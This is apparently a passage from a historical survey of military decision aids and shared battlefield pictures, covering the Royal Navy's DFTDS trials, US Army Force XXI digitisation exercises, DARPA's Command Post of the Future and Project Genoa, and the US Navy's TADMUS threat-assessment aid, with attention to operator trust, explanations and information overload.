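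| Evidence | Points against "hostile" | Points against "neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission matches a fighter's radar | 0 | 6 |
| Steady course in a civil air corridor | 4 | 0 |
| Speed typical of an airliner | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 6 |

"Hostile" wins by one point, only because of the transmission. If that signal belongs to another aircraft, "neutral" wins by five points to none. An operator who saw only the totals would know that the decision was close, but not that it depended on assigning that one signal to this aircraft.

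The DFTDS displayed its best hypothesis and kept the alternatives in memory. Operators could open a window with eight types of explanation, each on its own page and arranged in levels. They could also change either identity, join tracks that the system had kept apart, or separate tracks that it had joined.

### What the operators did

A. Simpson and G. N. Brander of the Defence Research Agency, also at Portsdown, studied how operators used the system. Their paper, "Seaworthy Trust", appears in *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995), the proceedings of a 1994 workshop in Cambridge. Participants there also debated how much authority such machines should have. The two main trials took place in June 1992 and February 1993. The second was the longest exercise in which anyone had used the system, and its operators had more experience.

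The researchers wanted to see what the operators would use the technology for, so they set no fixed tasks. They combined questionnaires and interviews with video recordings and the computer's logs so they could compare what the operators said with what they did.

Simpson and Brander name neither the ship nor the number of operators. Their percentages suggest a very small group. Every figure from the first trial is a multiple of 25, as it would be with four people, and almost every figure from the second is a multiple of 10. The exception is 38 per cent, which would fit three people out of eight. Personnel also changed between the trials, so small differences between these columns mean little:

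| Operators' answers | June 1992 | February 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the system | 50% | 40% |
| Did not trust it | 25% | 20% |
| Did not know whether they trusted it | 25% | 40% |
| Thought they knew how accurate it was | 50% | 90% |
| Were unsure whether it was predictable | 75% | 80% |
| Said they asked for explanations often or very often | 75% | 90% |
| Would never accept a hypothesis if they disagreed with its reasoning | 50% | 40% |

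The operators did not accept everything the system showed them. During the second trial they made 818 attempts to change a standard identity and 648 to change a platform identity. The paper does not give the number of tracks, so these attempts could represent a large or small share of the system's identities. It also does not compare the operators' changes with the true identities, so it is unclear whether the overrides improved the picture.

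Operators gave several reasons for stepping in. Often they had information that the computer lacked, from a lookout, a voice report or the officer of the watch. Sometimes they thought one of the system's rules was wrong. For example, the system labelled objects moving at 25 knots as aircraft, when the operator thought they were ships. In another case, the system always displayed certain contacts as "unknown", while the operator preferred "suspect" until there was proof otherwise. The second disagreement was more about caution than fact, so better sensors would not have settled it.

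Most operators, however, could not say why they would change a hypothesis, beyond a "gut feeling". Simpson and Brander thought the operators were probably using context, such as how the situation had developed and how similar situations had ended. Klein described this kind of recognition, which can mislead but may well have been an advantage over fixed rules.

Operators also joined tracks by hand to tidy the display. This is understandable on a crowded screen, but joining two tracks of separate objects would hide one of them.

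### Accuracy and predictability

Simpson and Brander concluded that accuracy and predictability mattered most to trust, and did not rank one above the other. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. In interviews, operators called both important and said they would quickly come to distrust a system that failed to meet their expectations. But none of the factors in the study was related to the operators' ratings of trust. As more operators came to think they knew how accurate the system was, more also became unsure whether they trusted it.

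The distinction between the two qualities is still useful. Suppose a system identifies 90 out of 100 tracks correctly. If all ten mistakes involve slow contacts, an operator can check the slow ones and accept the rest. If the mistakes could be anywhere, the operator must check all 100 tracks or accept that ten will be wrong. After the second trial, most operators were in the second position. They thought they knew how often the DFTDS was right, but could not predict when it would be wrong. They may have been right to find it unpredictable, because it did not always reach the same hypothesis from the same data.

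Simpson and Brander drew on the psychologist Bonnie Muir's theory that people need to match their trust to what a machine can do. They also cited an experiment by Muir and Neville Moray in which a small, variable error damaged trust as much as a large, constant one. The DFTDS trials could not separate such effects because operators' training varied and poor sensor performance disrupted the fusion. Simpson and Brander recommended a controlled experiment. A few years later, Miles wrote that engineers still struggled to specify the quality of information that automated sensors would deliver in real conditions, and that errors at that stage would affect every later step.

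### Explanations that few people opened

In the study's clearest result, nine out of ten operators in the second trial said they used explanations often or very often, but the logs and recordings showed that they rarely did. "Often" is vague, and the paper does not report how many times they opened the explanation window. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to judge an aid by questionnaires alone.

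Lack of time is a more plausible main cause than difficulty in opening the pages. After the second trial only 10 per cent of operators called access difficult, though some said the lower levels took a long time to reach. The designers had expected operators to be short of time, and hoped they would study the explanations in quiet periods and so learn when to rely on the system in a crisis.

The content of the explanations seems to have been a larger problem. After the first trial nobody said that the explanations lacked information they needed, but after the second 38 per cent did. The designers had meant the explanation pages mainly for commanders and for themselves, to check how the fusion software was working. A developer may want a list of the rules that fired, but an operator deciding whether to believe that a track is hostile needs to know which evidence counted, why the system rejected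 "neutral", and what new fact would change the result.

Some operators may not have wanted an explanation. One saw no reason to question the DFTDS because he accepted the output of other equipment, which he had never been able to question. Another said he trusted the system as long as he knew why it was wrong. Simpson and Brander related such comments to the sociologist Harry Collins's distinction between explanations that make a user feel happy with an answer and those that give the user grounds to reject it, which are the only kind that help an operator catch a mistake.

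An explanation is also easier to follow if the system reasons as its user does. After the second trial, 70 per cent of operators said that the DFTDS sometimes "thought" as they did, and the rest said it never did. Two other researchers who studied the system, B. M. Sherwood Jones and E. A. Northcote, argued that its reasoning should be based on the operators'. Simpson and Brander were less sure, because a machine may have to work differently to do better than people. However, a large minority of operators said they would reject any hypothesis whose reasoning seemed wrong, which would lead them to reject some correct ones.

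### Showing doubt

The DFTDS showed its uncertainty as penalty points in the explanation window and as a single letter beside a track on the main display. The letter warned of some problems, such as an ambiguous association. Nobody opened the page with the penalty points during the recorded parts of the second trial. In *SANDERLING Final Report* (1990), the summary of the Logica study, Jenkins and Kennedy had given high priority to research on reasoning about uncertainty and had considered the system's physical interface already well developed. The trials suggest that displaying the uncertainty needed at least as much work as calculating it.

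Operators told Simpson and Brander that they wanted a clearer display, preferably a graphic one, and to see how many points each piece of evidence had contributed. The paper cites research suggesting that numerical probabilities help designers but mean little to users, and other research in which probabilities increased users' confidence in a system. Both findings can be true, because a number can reassure people who make little use of it, but greater confidence is an improvement only if the system is reliable.

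Graphics can show uncertainty about position more easily than uncertainty about identity. A shaded area can show that an aircraft is within half a mile of its estimated position. But a track normally has one symbol, and a symbol that means "60 per cent hostile" may be slower to read than two plain ones. Sherwood Jones, in a separate paper in Taylor and Reising, wrote that the most common failure in handling probabilities was to give a single value where a range was needed.

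The third possibility is to show several hypotheses. Logica had hoped that fusion systems might reduce "hypothesis fixation", in which a team clings to its first explanation. A display that shows only the best hypothesis seems poorly suited to reducing fixation, and could even encourage it. But showing every alternative is impractical, because ten tracks with two possible identities each produce 1,024 possible pictures. Simpson and Brander left open how many alternatives an operator could cope with, and in what circumstances.

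One operator said that his willingness to accept a hypothesis he disagreed with would depend on the tactical situation and on what might happen if it was wrong. His comment suggests a compromise, in which a system could show a second identity only when the scores were close and the two identities called for different actions. It would show both "hostile" and "neutral" for the aircraft in the example, but only one identity if the choice was between two kinds of airliner.

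## Sharing the picture across a force: battlefield awareness programmes and their field trials

The Royal Navy's trial system produced a picture for one ship's team. In the mid-1990s the US Army tried to give a common picture to thousands of soldiers, including tank crews who had relied on a paper map and a radio. Some senior officers expected this to change who won wars.

### The claim that the side with the better view wins

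*Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (Libicki and Johnson, 1995) collected essays on this idea, with an introduction by Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Owens pointed out that the United States was already buying better sensors, better networks and more accurate weapons, and argued that these would be far more valuable once they worked together. Commanders would then watch a wide area continuously and in any weather, send the right unit against each target, see the result at once and strike again.

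Much of the expected advantage came from speed. If one side needs 20 minutes to notice a change, decide what to do and act, and the other needs 40, the faster side will have moved again by the time the slower side's orders take effect, so those orders will no longer fit the situation. Officers called this getting inside the enemy's decision cycle.

The idea could also save money. Johnson noted that the defence budget had fallen by 35 per cent in a decade and that American forces were about 40 per cent smaller than during the Gulf War. A force that could find an invading army quickly might stop it from a distance, with fewer troops and munitions.

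Owens answered several objections. He agreed that war would always be confusing, and claimed only that Americans would be less confused than their opponents. He told critics who feared an attack on the network that it had enough spare parts and routes to degrade slowly instead of collapsing. Others thought the idea suited only open desert, and he answered that it was still better to know more in a city or a jungle. He said much less about how people would turn the information into understanding.

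Libicki's own essay was more cautious. He considered a single image of an area 200 nautical miles square, detailed enough to show objects ten centimetres across. At eight bytes for each of about 14 trillion ten-centimetre squares, the image would take up roughly a hundred trillion bytes. No radio link could keep sending that much, so the sensors would have to filter their data and report only what seemed interesting. Libicki expected AI to take over much of the object recognition, but thought it hard to predict whether such large software projects would succeed. He also saw that any filter could discard the first signs of a surprise attack.

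Even a perfect image cannot show intentions. Libicki wrote that a tank where no tank should be is enough evidence of an invasion, but that a sensor detecting a pickup truck cannot show whether the people inside are armed and hostile. The Stark and Vincennes incidents had already shown that intentions could be hard to judge outside guerrilla warfare too.

Endsley and Jones (1997) argued in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* that having more data than the enemy is not enough. Each unit needs different information, its needs change during the battle, and its people must understand what they receive in time to use it. The command centre in the Gulf War could already handle 152,000 messages a day, or almost two a second. A larger network would bring more messages without giving anyone more time to read them.

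Libicki (1997), in *Information Dominance*, later defined information dominance as superiority in information sufficient to bring military dominance. That makes it true by definition that the side with information dominance wins. The Army could usefully test in the field whether a particular set of equipment gave a force that much of an advantage.

### How the digitised force worked

The Army called its programme Force XXI, and used the word "digitisation" for fitting computers and data radios throughout a force. The main new system was Force XXI Battle Command, Brigade and Below (FBCB2). Its prototype was a computer and satellite positioning receiver that engineers could bolt into an existing vehicle. Hanna (1997) reported in *Task Force XXI* that a toughened commercial computer costing $20,000 worked as well as a $100,000 military model.

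For friendly vehicles the process was automatic:

1. The receiver calculates the vehicle's position from satellite signals.
2. The computer sends the position and the vehicle's identity by radio, without any action by the crew.
3. Other radios pass the message on through a network called the Tactical Internet.
4. The computers that receive it move the vehicle's symbol on their maps.

Enemy vehicles didn't report their positions, so someone had to find them. A scout might see a tank, estimate its location and enter it on the computer. Drones and radar aircraft supplied other sightings. Before sharing the sightings, intelligence staff had to combine them into one picture. This was the same data fusion problem the Royal Navy faced, but with reports from many more places. When a tank moved, someone also had to correct or remove its symbol on the map.

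Each of these steps takes time, and people can forget to do them. During an exercise in April 2001, a sergeant located an opposing battalion from eight kilometres away and destroyed 15 vehicles before being "killed" himself. Nextgov's *Digitized force prevails in desert* (2001) reports that he never entered the enemy vehicles on his computer, so no symbols for them appeared on anyone else's screen.

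FBCB2 combined position, intelligence and vehicle data and drew the results on a map. It contained very little that anyone would have called AI, and people still had to recognise the enemy and work out what he was trying to do.

### How quickly a symbol goes out of date

The possible error in a moving vehicle's position is its speed multiplied by the age of the report. At 40 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers about 11 metres in a second. If a report of its position is five minutes old, it may be 3.3 kilometres away:

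40 km/h × (5 ÷ 60) h = 3.3 km

If nobody knows which way it went, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 35 square kilometres. After ten minutes the circle is four times as large. Artillery aimed at the symbol will probably miss, and a tank crew that trusts it may be watching the wrong hill.

*Digitizing the Battlefield* (Shipley, 1998), a British colonel's study of the American trials, gave the typical delay for position messages as a second or less and their accuracy as about ten metres. A friendly symbol could be correct to within a few vehicle lengths while an enemy symbol beside it was wrong by kilometres. Unless the display marks the age of each report, the two look equally reliable. An empty part of the map may mean either that no enemy is there or that nobody has looked.

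There were also delays inside headquarters. *Battlefield Automation* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found that the Army's separate systems for manoeuvre, artillery and air defence did not update one another automatically. If someone corrected a friendly unit's position in the manoeuvre system, staff had to type the change into the other systems or send them a message. Until they did, the officers directing artillery could have an older picture than the officers moving the troops.

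### Desert Hammer VI

The Army tried much of this equipment in 1994 in an experiment called Desert Hammer VI at the National Training Center, an exercise ground in California's Mojave Desert. Visiting units fight mock battles there against a resident opposing force that knows the ground well, while instruments record movements and hits. A battalion-sized force from Fort Knox had digital equipment in the vehicles of its commanders, down to platoon leaders. It also had a digital command vehicle, scout helicopters and a drone. Analysts compared its battles with those of conventional units that visited the centre at around the same time.

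The digital force did not consistently beat the opposing force. It lost about as many vehicles for each enemy vehicle it destroyed as conventional units did, and sometimes more.

In his 1996 monograph *Information Systems and the Heavy Force*, Troutman, an Army officer, looked for improvements that this ratio might have hidden. He added results from an earlier, partly digital unit and examined the battles in more detail.

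| Measure | Digital units | Conventional units |
|---|---|---|
| Share of enemy vehicle losses caused by artillery, in defence | 9% | 3% |
| The same share, in planned attacks | 11% and 47% | 4% |
| Artillery missions fired per defence | 28 | 16 |
| Artillery missions fired per planned attack | 19.7 | 14.7 |
| Average length of a planned attack | 119 minutes | 170 minutes |

The digital units attacked faster and called on artillery more often, which fits the claim that better information speeds up a force. But their artillery was generally no more accurate, and they destroyed fewer vehicles in their attacks than the conventional units. Part of the difference in artillery's share of enemy losses comes from the conventional units' heavy use of aircraft, which caused 72 per cent of the enemy's losses when those units attacked.

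Troutman also used a statistical model to separate the effect of the equipment from those of training, type of battle and numbers of vehicles. He found that digital units destroyed vehicles slightly faster with direct fire, an advantage he estimated was worth less than one extra tank. This result is uncertain because there were so few digital battles to study.

Too little training is the most obvious reason for the disappointing performance. The Fort Knox unit's main preparatory exercise had been cancelled, and its vehicles had driven 316 miles in training, compared with an average of 749 for the conventional units. Its tank crews also couldn't use the laser rangefinders that calculated an enemy vehicle's position and passed it to the network, because the beams could damage people's eyes. The shared picture therefore lacked one of its quickest sources of enemy positions.

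Some failures were harder to excuse. In one battle the leading unit drove into an ambush and the rest of the force followed it. Reviewers found that leaders had focused so closely on their displays that they lost track of the ground around them. In another, an observer thought the defenders had "possibly the clearest view of any battlefield in history". But they had not rehearsed their counterattack properly, and the opposing commander chose a route where they could not concentrate their fire. It also helped him that the vehicle serving as the hub of the defenders' digital network was destroyed early. A year after this battle, Owens gave his assurance that such systems would degrade slowly.

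There were successes too. In one attack, headquarters sent a company commander the exact location of a simulated chemical strike, and he redirected his unit around it. The same message helped a neighbouring company. The warning worked well because the location was fixed, so the information stayed accurate, and because the recipients could act on it immediately.

### Task Force XXI

For the next major trial, which was much larger, the Army equipped a brigade of about 5,000 soldiers and modified more than 900 vehicles into over 180 configurations. After training in Texas, the brigade fought at the National Training Center for two weeks in March 1997. Some 1,200 contractors from 48 companies gave advice and kept the equipment working.

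Officials at the Army's test command could not identify a significant increase in the brigade's effectiveness over conventional units. GAO's *Battlefield Automation* (1998) reports that the command also found poor message completion rates. The Pentagon's independent test office criticised the digital connections, the immature equipment and the procedures for using it. It also found weak tactical skills, which it blamed on too little training as a unit. Insufficient training had also been a problem in Desert Hammer, so neither trial shows what a well-trained digital force could have done.

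Shipley's report of fast position messages is compatible with the test command's poor completion rates, because a network can deliver some messages within a second and lose others entirely. Soldiers would see current positions for most vehicles and old ones for those whose reports had not arrived. Shipley found that this unreliability reduced soldiers' confidence in the system.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Digital battlefield* reported that an estimated 10 to 15 per cent of voice radio messages also failed to reach their intended recipients. Engineers traced the fault to how the radio's anti-jamming protection responded to an unusually large number of transmissions. The loss mattered because company and platoon commanders preferred to talk once in contact with the enemy. Talking was faster than using a computer, and a commander could hear from someone's voice how urgent a problem was.

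The network was meant to extend the picture beyond headquarters, but Hanna concluded that it was far more useful to senior commanders than to soldiers in the middle of a fight, who had little time to look at it. He also worried that senior officers might use their better view to direct subordinates too closely, and that leaders might hesitate whenever the picture was incomplete.

According to Shipley, the brigade's staff seemed to take longer to combine information from so many sources, and commanders at every level became so overloaded that it delayed their decisions. Only a minority could cope with both the amount of information and the pressure to decide quickly. This is the strongest evidence against the original claim, because speed was supposed to be the main advantage. Signs of overload, particularly with intelligence reports, had already appeared in Focused Dispatch, a smaller exercise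 in 1994 and 1995.

The Army had also expected fewer friendly-fire incidents, since every crew could see where friendly vehicles were, but the number did not fall. Shipley suggested two possible reasons: the large number of vehicles on the ground and the small number that carried a separate device for identifying friendly targets. Another possible reason is that a gunner has only seconds to match the vehicle in his sights to a symbol on a map, and a position accurate enough for moving a company may not show which of two nearby vehicles is friendly.

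The exercise was easier than war in two respects. It took place in open desert, where sensors have a clear view, and the Army did not allow the opposing force to jam the network or break into it. Hanna pointed out that an enemy who captured a working computer might see the position of every friendly vehicle.

### Better results in simulation

Army analysts used data from the March exercise to model how the brigade would have performed if it had relied more heavily on its digital information. The brigade was more effective in the model, but the analysts assumed that soldiers can rely on such information during a battle, which was one of the main things the field exercise was testing.

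In November 1997 the Army extended its trials to a whole division, using a computer to simulate the fighting. The division's headquarters staff took part, but no troops manoeuvred in the field. Analysts at Fort Leavenworth concluded that the digital division was deadlier than a conventional one, survived better and had more control over the pace of the battle.

Both sets of results could be correct. Headquarters staff had more time than tank crews to study a display, and Hanna's observations suggest they gained more from it. But a simulation can leave out much of what went wrong in the desert, such as a sergeant who does not report what he sees, or a commander who stares at his screen and misses the ambush. GAO judged the evidence inconclusive because field units had shown no significant gain and the favourable results came from modelling and simulation.

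The Army went ahead with plans to equip its first digital division by December 2000, even though it had postponed FBCB2's full operational test until November 2001. By the time of the test, it expected to have committed $128.5 million to 3,098 sets. GAO called this strategy highly risky. Years later, in *Crack in the Foundation*, McMaster was still challenging the assumption that American forces would have dominant knowledge in future wars.

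### Sending pictures and maps by satellite

DARPA, meanwhile, worked on sending information that was too bulky for the Army's radios. *Battlefield awareness and data dissemination (BADD) advanced concept technology demonstration* (Rockmore and Douglass, 1996) describes a three-phase programme whose first phase began in October 1995. BADD was meant to give field commanders material that had previously stayed at large headquarters, including aerial photographs, detailed maps and intelligence reports.

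Sending photographs needed a new channel because the slowest service on the military's Milstar satellites had a top speed of 2,400 bits a second. At that speed, a one-megabyte photograph, which contains eight million bits, would take about 56 minutes to arrive. At 1.5 million bits a second, it would take a little over five seconds.

The military's Global Broadcast Service worked like satellite television. A ground station sent images, maps, weather data and orders up to a satellite, which broadcast them over a wide area to anyone with a suitable dish and receiver. The Army planned to give its first digital division 27 receiving terminals, one for each of its command posts. Because the broadcast went only one way, users had to request anything extra over another link.

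A fast broadcast can easily make overload worse. BADD's designers wanted each headquarters to describe what it needed in a profile, such as images of one valley from the past day, so that software could select matching items and store them on a local computer. The staff could then find an image without searching everything the satellite had sent. Most of this was database and communications engineering, with a little automated matching. Profiles have a weakness that Libicki had noticed in sensor filters. If the enemy appears in a valley nobody asked about, the image may never reach the commander who needs it.

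### Command Post of the Future

DARPA's Command Post of the Future, which began in the late 1990s, dealt more directly with understanding. According to Wilson in Military & Aerospace Electronics, DARPA brought in senior and retired officers to work with the laboratories and test ideas in experiments. The programme's leaders did not want to computerise existing procedures, because they thought many merely reflected the limits of older equipment.

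In an ordinary headquarters, briefing slides start going out of date while officers are still preparing them. Command Post of the Future let officers build displays from live data. An officer could put a group of units on a map, add a table of their supplies and draw a proposed route. Colleagues elsewhere could open the same display, change the route and discuss it over a voice link while everyone watched. FBCB2 mostly showed people where vehicles were, while Command Post of the Future also let them show one another what they thought the positions meant.

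AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported that commanders normally understood only about 27 per cent of what was happening on a battlefield. In DARPA's experiments, better visual displays raised the figure above 85 per cent, and working together raised it to about 92 per cent. The measure covered the forces present, their weaknesses, what they might do next and what the enemy intended.

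The percentages warrant some caution because understanding has no natural unit, and the result depends on which questions the experimenters ask and how they mark the answers. AFCEA does not say how many officers took part or whether those who understood more also made better decisions. Still, most of the reported gain came from changing how people saw information, which supports Endsley and Jones's view that more data was not enough.

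The Defense Department story *Division Uses 'Command Post of Future'* (2004) records that the system was first used in operations in 2004, when the 1st Cavalry Division took it to Baghdad. It linked the division's headquarters with five brigades. Defense Update notes that commanders could meet without travelling and draw on the same map from different places. It also notes that the Army took over the programme from DARPA in February 2006. Later that year, American forces in Iraq had more than 500 units of the system, according to Defense Update's *Collaboration on the Battlefield*. That number is good evidence that commanders found the system useful, but it does not show how much the system improved their decisions.

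The system's success depended on live data, flexible displays and communication between people, and owed little to AI. People therefore had to catch errors themselves, and sharing could spread those errors. Aboard the Vincennes, one mistaken report of an F-14 had influenced a whole room. A wrong symbol on a shared map can influence several headquarters, each of which may take the others' acceptance of it as confirmation.

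### Project Genoa

Project Genoa, another DARPA effort of the late 1990s, let teams examine the reasoning behind a judgement. It was for analysts and officials trying to spot a crisis early, who usually had days rather than minutes. A team broke a large question, such as whether one country was about to attack another, into smaller ones about troop movements, supplies and political statements. For each smaller question, an analyst chose an answer on a scale from reassuring to alarming and attached the evidence. The software then combined the answers using a rule the team had picked.

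The rule for combining answers could change the conclusion. Answers of 1, 1 and 5 on a five-point scale average 2.3, which looks fairly calm, but a rule that takes the highest answer gives 5. Colleagues could see which answer had caused the alarm, open the evidence for it and disagree. The software did little reasoning beyond this arithmetic. Its advantage over a shared map was that it recorded why people believed something, but filling in the answers took time that a tank commander or a ship's captain would not have had.

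## Judging whether an aircraft is a threat: the US Navy's TADMUS aid

A shared map can show a captain where an aircraft is, but the captain still has to judge what it is about to do. The US Navy built the TADMUS aid to help the captain and the tactical action officer make that judgement. It ran on a personal computer next to the ship's existing displays. In the baseline experiment, its designers had watched experienced officers forget altitudes, warnings and whole aircraft, so they wanted a display that would reduce how much officers had to remember.

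Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, set out three aims for the aid: to present information in the way officers reason about it, to reduce how much they had to remember, and to replace numbers with graphics where possible. They also wanted to leave as much of the decision as they could to the officers, so they decided against filtering the data or processing them heavily. The aid did do some processing, labelling aircraft as threats or non-threats and ranking them by importance.

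### One aircraft on six displays

The aircraft in Hutchins and colleagues' example, track number 7022, descended from 14,000 to 10,000 feet in a minute. Suppose, with invented details, that it is 32 nautical miles away and flying straight at the ship at 420 knots, or seven miles a minute. It is close to a civil air corridor and has not answered the radio. It could be an airliner descending to land or an attacker getting into position.

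*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes the six modules in the first version of the aid. The three at the top of the screen were for deciding quickly whether to shoot. The lower three were for examining one aircraft more closely and keeping watch on the others.

The track summary showed the latest readings for the selected aircraft in labelled, aligned columns. For 7022, the officer would see the altitude, speed, course, bearing and range, and the aid's assessment, "threat" or "non-threat". In the second version, an arrow beside the altitude showed whether it was rising, steady or falling, which a single figure such as 10,000 feet cannot show.

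The track history, later renamed the track profile, plotted altitude against distance from the ship and kept the earlier positions on the screen. Aircraft 7022 would appear as a line sloping down towards the ship, from 14,000 feet at 39 miles to 10,000 feet at 32. The graph also showed how far the ship's own weapons could reach and where the aircraft could launch its weapons, assuming the worst about what it carried. If the worst case were an Exocet with a range of 38 miles, the officer could see that 7022 had come within launching distance less than a minute earlier. On the older displays, the officer had to recall the missile's range or ask somebody.

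The response manager showed what the ship's battle orders required and when. Each action had a horizontal bar running from the earliest range at which it would be useful to the latest. A line marked the aircraft's present range and moved across the bars as it approached. With invented limits, the officer would see something like this for 7022:

| Action | Earliest (miles) | Latest (miles) | Time left with the aircraft at 32 miles |
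|---|---|---|---|
| Radio query | 50 | 25 | One more minute |
| Radio warning | 39 | 18 | Two more minutes |
| Illuminate with fire-control radar | 25 | 11 | Starts in one minute |
| Decide whether to fire | 18 | 11 | Starts in two minutes |

The actual display showed the ranges, and the officer had to judge the time. A faster aircraft crosses the same bar sooner, so at 600 knots the two minutes left for the warning would fall to 84 seconds.

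Near a coast, there may be no right time to warn an aircraft. In the programme's scenarios, crews had to check under the rules of engagement that an aircraft had left its own country's airspace before they warned it. But according to Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, a potential attacker in places like the Persian Gulf could often launch a missile before leaving that airspace. Most of the incorrect warnings in the baseline experiment either went to aircraft still inside the 12-mile limit of that airspace or were at the wrong level of urgency. The second version of the aid shaded the limit on its map, which let crews see whether an aircraft had crossed it but could not remove the risk of waiting until it had.

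The module called basis for assessment dealt with the question of what 7022 was. It worked from a fixed set of possible conclusions and treated each piece of data as pointing to one of them. If some of the data pointed the other way, the module listed the assumptions an officer would have to make to explain them. It also listed what nobody knew yet. For 7022 the result might be:

| | "Threat" | "Non-threat" |
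|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Rapid descent, course straight at the ship, no answer by radio | Close to a civil air corridor, no military radar detected |
| Evidence against | Close to a civil air corridor, no military radar detected | Rapid descent, course straight at the ship, no answer by radio |
| Assumptions | It carries a weapon and the pilot has switched off the radar | It is about to land and the crew is listening to another frequency |

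Each assumption suggests something to check. Morrison and colleagues gave the example of sending a friendly aircraft to see whether the contact was carrying a weapon. But 7022 was four and a half minutes away, so this would work only if a friendly aircraft was already nearby.

The aid showed evidence against an assessment to counter confirmation bias. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison cite a study in which experienced air-defence personnel showed this bias and three others while doing their normal work. In an earlier study of Army intelligence analysts, displays that explicitly showed the uncertainty about enemy positions had reduced confirmation bias.

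The comparison to normal values checked eight characteristics of the aircraft against the ranges typical of a threat and of a non-threat. A coloured square for each characteristic showed whether the value fitted, did not fit or was unknown. The officer could move the cursor over a square to see details, such as that the radar signal came from a Cyrano IV, a set associated with the Mirage F1, and that the aircraft might carry an Exocet. This saved a conversation with the electronic warfare operator. But because the ranges were fixed, a small change in a value could change the colour of a square. If the limit for a low-flying threat was 10,000 feet, the altitude square for 7022 would change colour between 10,050 and 9,950 feet.

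The last module, the track priority listing and alerts, showed the ten contacts that the aid ranked highest, with each one's next action, urgency ("immediate", "watch" or "low priority") and most recent alert. The alerts followed preset criteria, which might well have included a fall of 4,000 feet in a minute. The other modules could help only an officer who had already selected 7022, but this one could draw attention to it while everyone was looking at something else, as the Stark's officers were when the Mirage turned.

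### Status and command displays

A command display for 7022 might read "warn" or "engage", while a status display shows its falling altitude, shrinking range and lack of a radio reply, and lets the officer decide what to do. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison classed all six modules as status displays, and supported this design with two pieces of research.

In 1992 Andre and Wickens studied displays for aircraft decision aids and found that people performed better with a status display than with one that gave commands. They thought this was because a person who receives a command has to work out what situation would justify it. A captain who sees "engage" would want to run through the reasons before giving the order, which would use up much of the time the command was supposed to save. The TADMUS researchers also took from Crocoll and Coury's 1990 paper on status information and recommendations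 the argument that the user must be able to verify a recommended action when a mistake would be so serious.

For the same reason, the aid could display the original readings for any contact. Officers who tried early versions had said they wanted to see these before deciding to fire. The readings could help an officer notice when the aid had misinterpreted correct data, but not when the data itself was wrong. Aboard the Vincennes, a graph of altitude might have led somebody to question the report that the aircraft was descending, but the stray transponder code would still have entered the aid.

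However, the aid combined a status display with a response manager that named actions, as Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison acknowledged. They hoped it would assist officers without giving them a "checklist mentality".

St. John (1998), in *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare Tactical Decision*, tested whether such a list affects what officers order. Sixteen naval officers looked at printed pictures of eight situations, each for up to 15 seconds. In five of them the aircraft was probably commercial and in three it was probably hostile. Every picture included a response manager, and each officer saw the whole set with three versions of it:

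- a general list of defensive and offensive actions, the same for every aircraft;
- a short list chosen for the type of aircraft, which for commercial ones contained only five mild defensive actions;
- the full list, with colours marking the actions that suited the aircraft.

The officers could order any action, whether or not it was on the list. For the commercial aircraft, they chose milder actions when they saw the short list. The direction of this effect is clear, but its size is hard to interpret because St. John scored every action on the short commercial list as zero. With the coloured list they behaved much as they did with the general one, so leaving actions out mattered more than recommending some of them. The lists made no reliable difference for the hostile aircraft, although St. John had found a difference in an earlier experiment.

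The list changed the orders officers gave but not their ratings of how threatening each aircraft was. Officers who had served as captains or tactical action officers were influenced just as much as those with less experience. Many participants went through the visible actions one by one, some with a finger on the page. These results are a problem for the idea that an expert who has understood the situation already knows what to do. They also mean that a list of options can steer a decision almost as a command would. If the aid classified 7022 as an airliner and offered only the mild actions, an officer might never consider illuminating it with radar, even while rating it as dangerous. None of the participants disagreed with St. John's classifications, so the experiment does not show what happens when the classification is wrong.

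Seven of the ten officers St. John asked preferred the coloured list. Three preferred the general one and worried that the other versions classified aircraft too early.

### Eight teams and 32 runs

The main trial of the first version took place in the same laboratory as the baseline experiment. Eight expert teams each played four scenarios, two with the aid and two with only the existing displays, for a total of 32 runs. Morrison and colleagues varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The peacekeeping scenarios involved a great many aircraft in a short time, and a significant number of them were hard to interpret.

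| Measure | Result with the aid |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway through a scenario | More |
| Critical contacts identified late in a scenario | No difference |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More |
| Aircraft warned or illuminated with radar | No difference |
| Messages exchanging sensor data | Fewer |
| Share of messages that concerned critical contacts | No significant difference |

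To measure the first two, the researchers asked the captain and tactical action officer at set times which contacts mattered most, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. The aid no longer made a difference by the end of a scenario, probably because the dangerous aircraft were obvious to everyone by then. The early gain is useful because a captain who notices an aircraft sooner has more ways to respond.

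The result for warnings is harder to interpret. Morrison and colleagues had expected teams with the aid to postpone provocative actions, because a captain who understands the situation can wait. When they found no difference, several of their experts argued that warnings were a poor measure, since a captain may be right to leave an aircraft alone. That is fair for harmless aircraft, but late and missing warnings had been a common failure in the earlier experiments, and the response manager was supposed to prevent them. One possible reason it didn't is that it may not have shown which warnings the team had already given. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe colours for completed actions, while Morrison and colleagues report that the aid gave no information about those actions.

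The teams also talked less, with a significant drop in routine exchanges of sensor data. The trial's summary refers to significantly fewer messages "to clarify the tactical situation", but the detailed results show no overall difference in these clarifications, which made up about a fifth of all messages. Fewer of them concerned speed, altitude or electronic signals, but officers still had to ask where a contact was, because the aid had no link to the ship's main map.

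Less talk can be an advantage. During one run, a captain heard the tactical action officer order a warning and immediately saw why from the track history, so neither had to explain. But talking to an operator can reveal that a signal is weak or its source doubtful, and a coloured square would remove the reason to have that conversation.

Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the aid in 66 per cent of the samples. The captains used it somewhat more than the tactical action officers. Both looked mostly at the top half of the display, which showed the summary, the graph and the response bars. The officers rated the aid 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness and 4.16 out of 5 for ease of use. They found the modules that were mostly text harder to use, especially the list of alerts. They thought the basis for assessment helped substantially when data conflicted and they had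 time to read it, which may not be often in combat.

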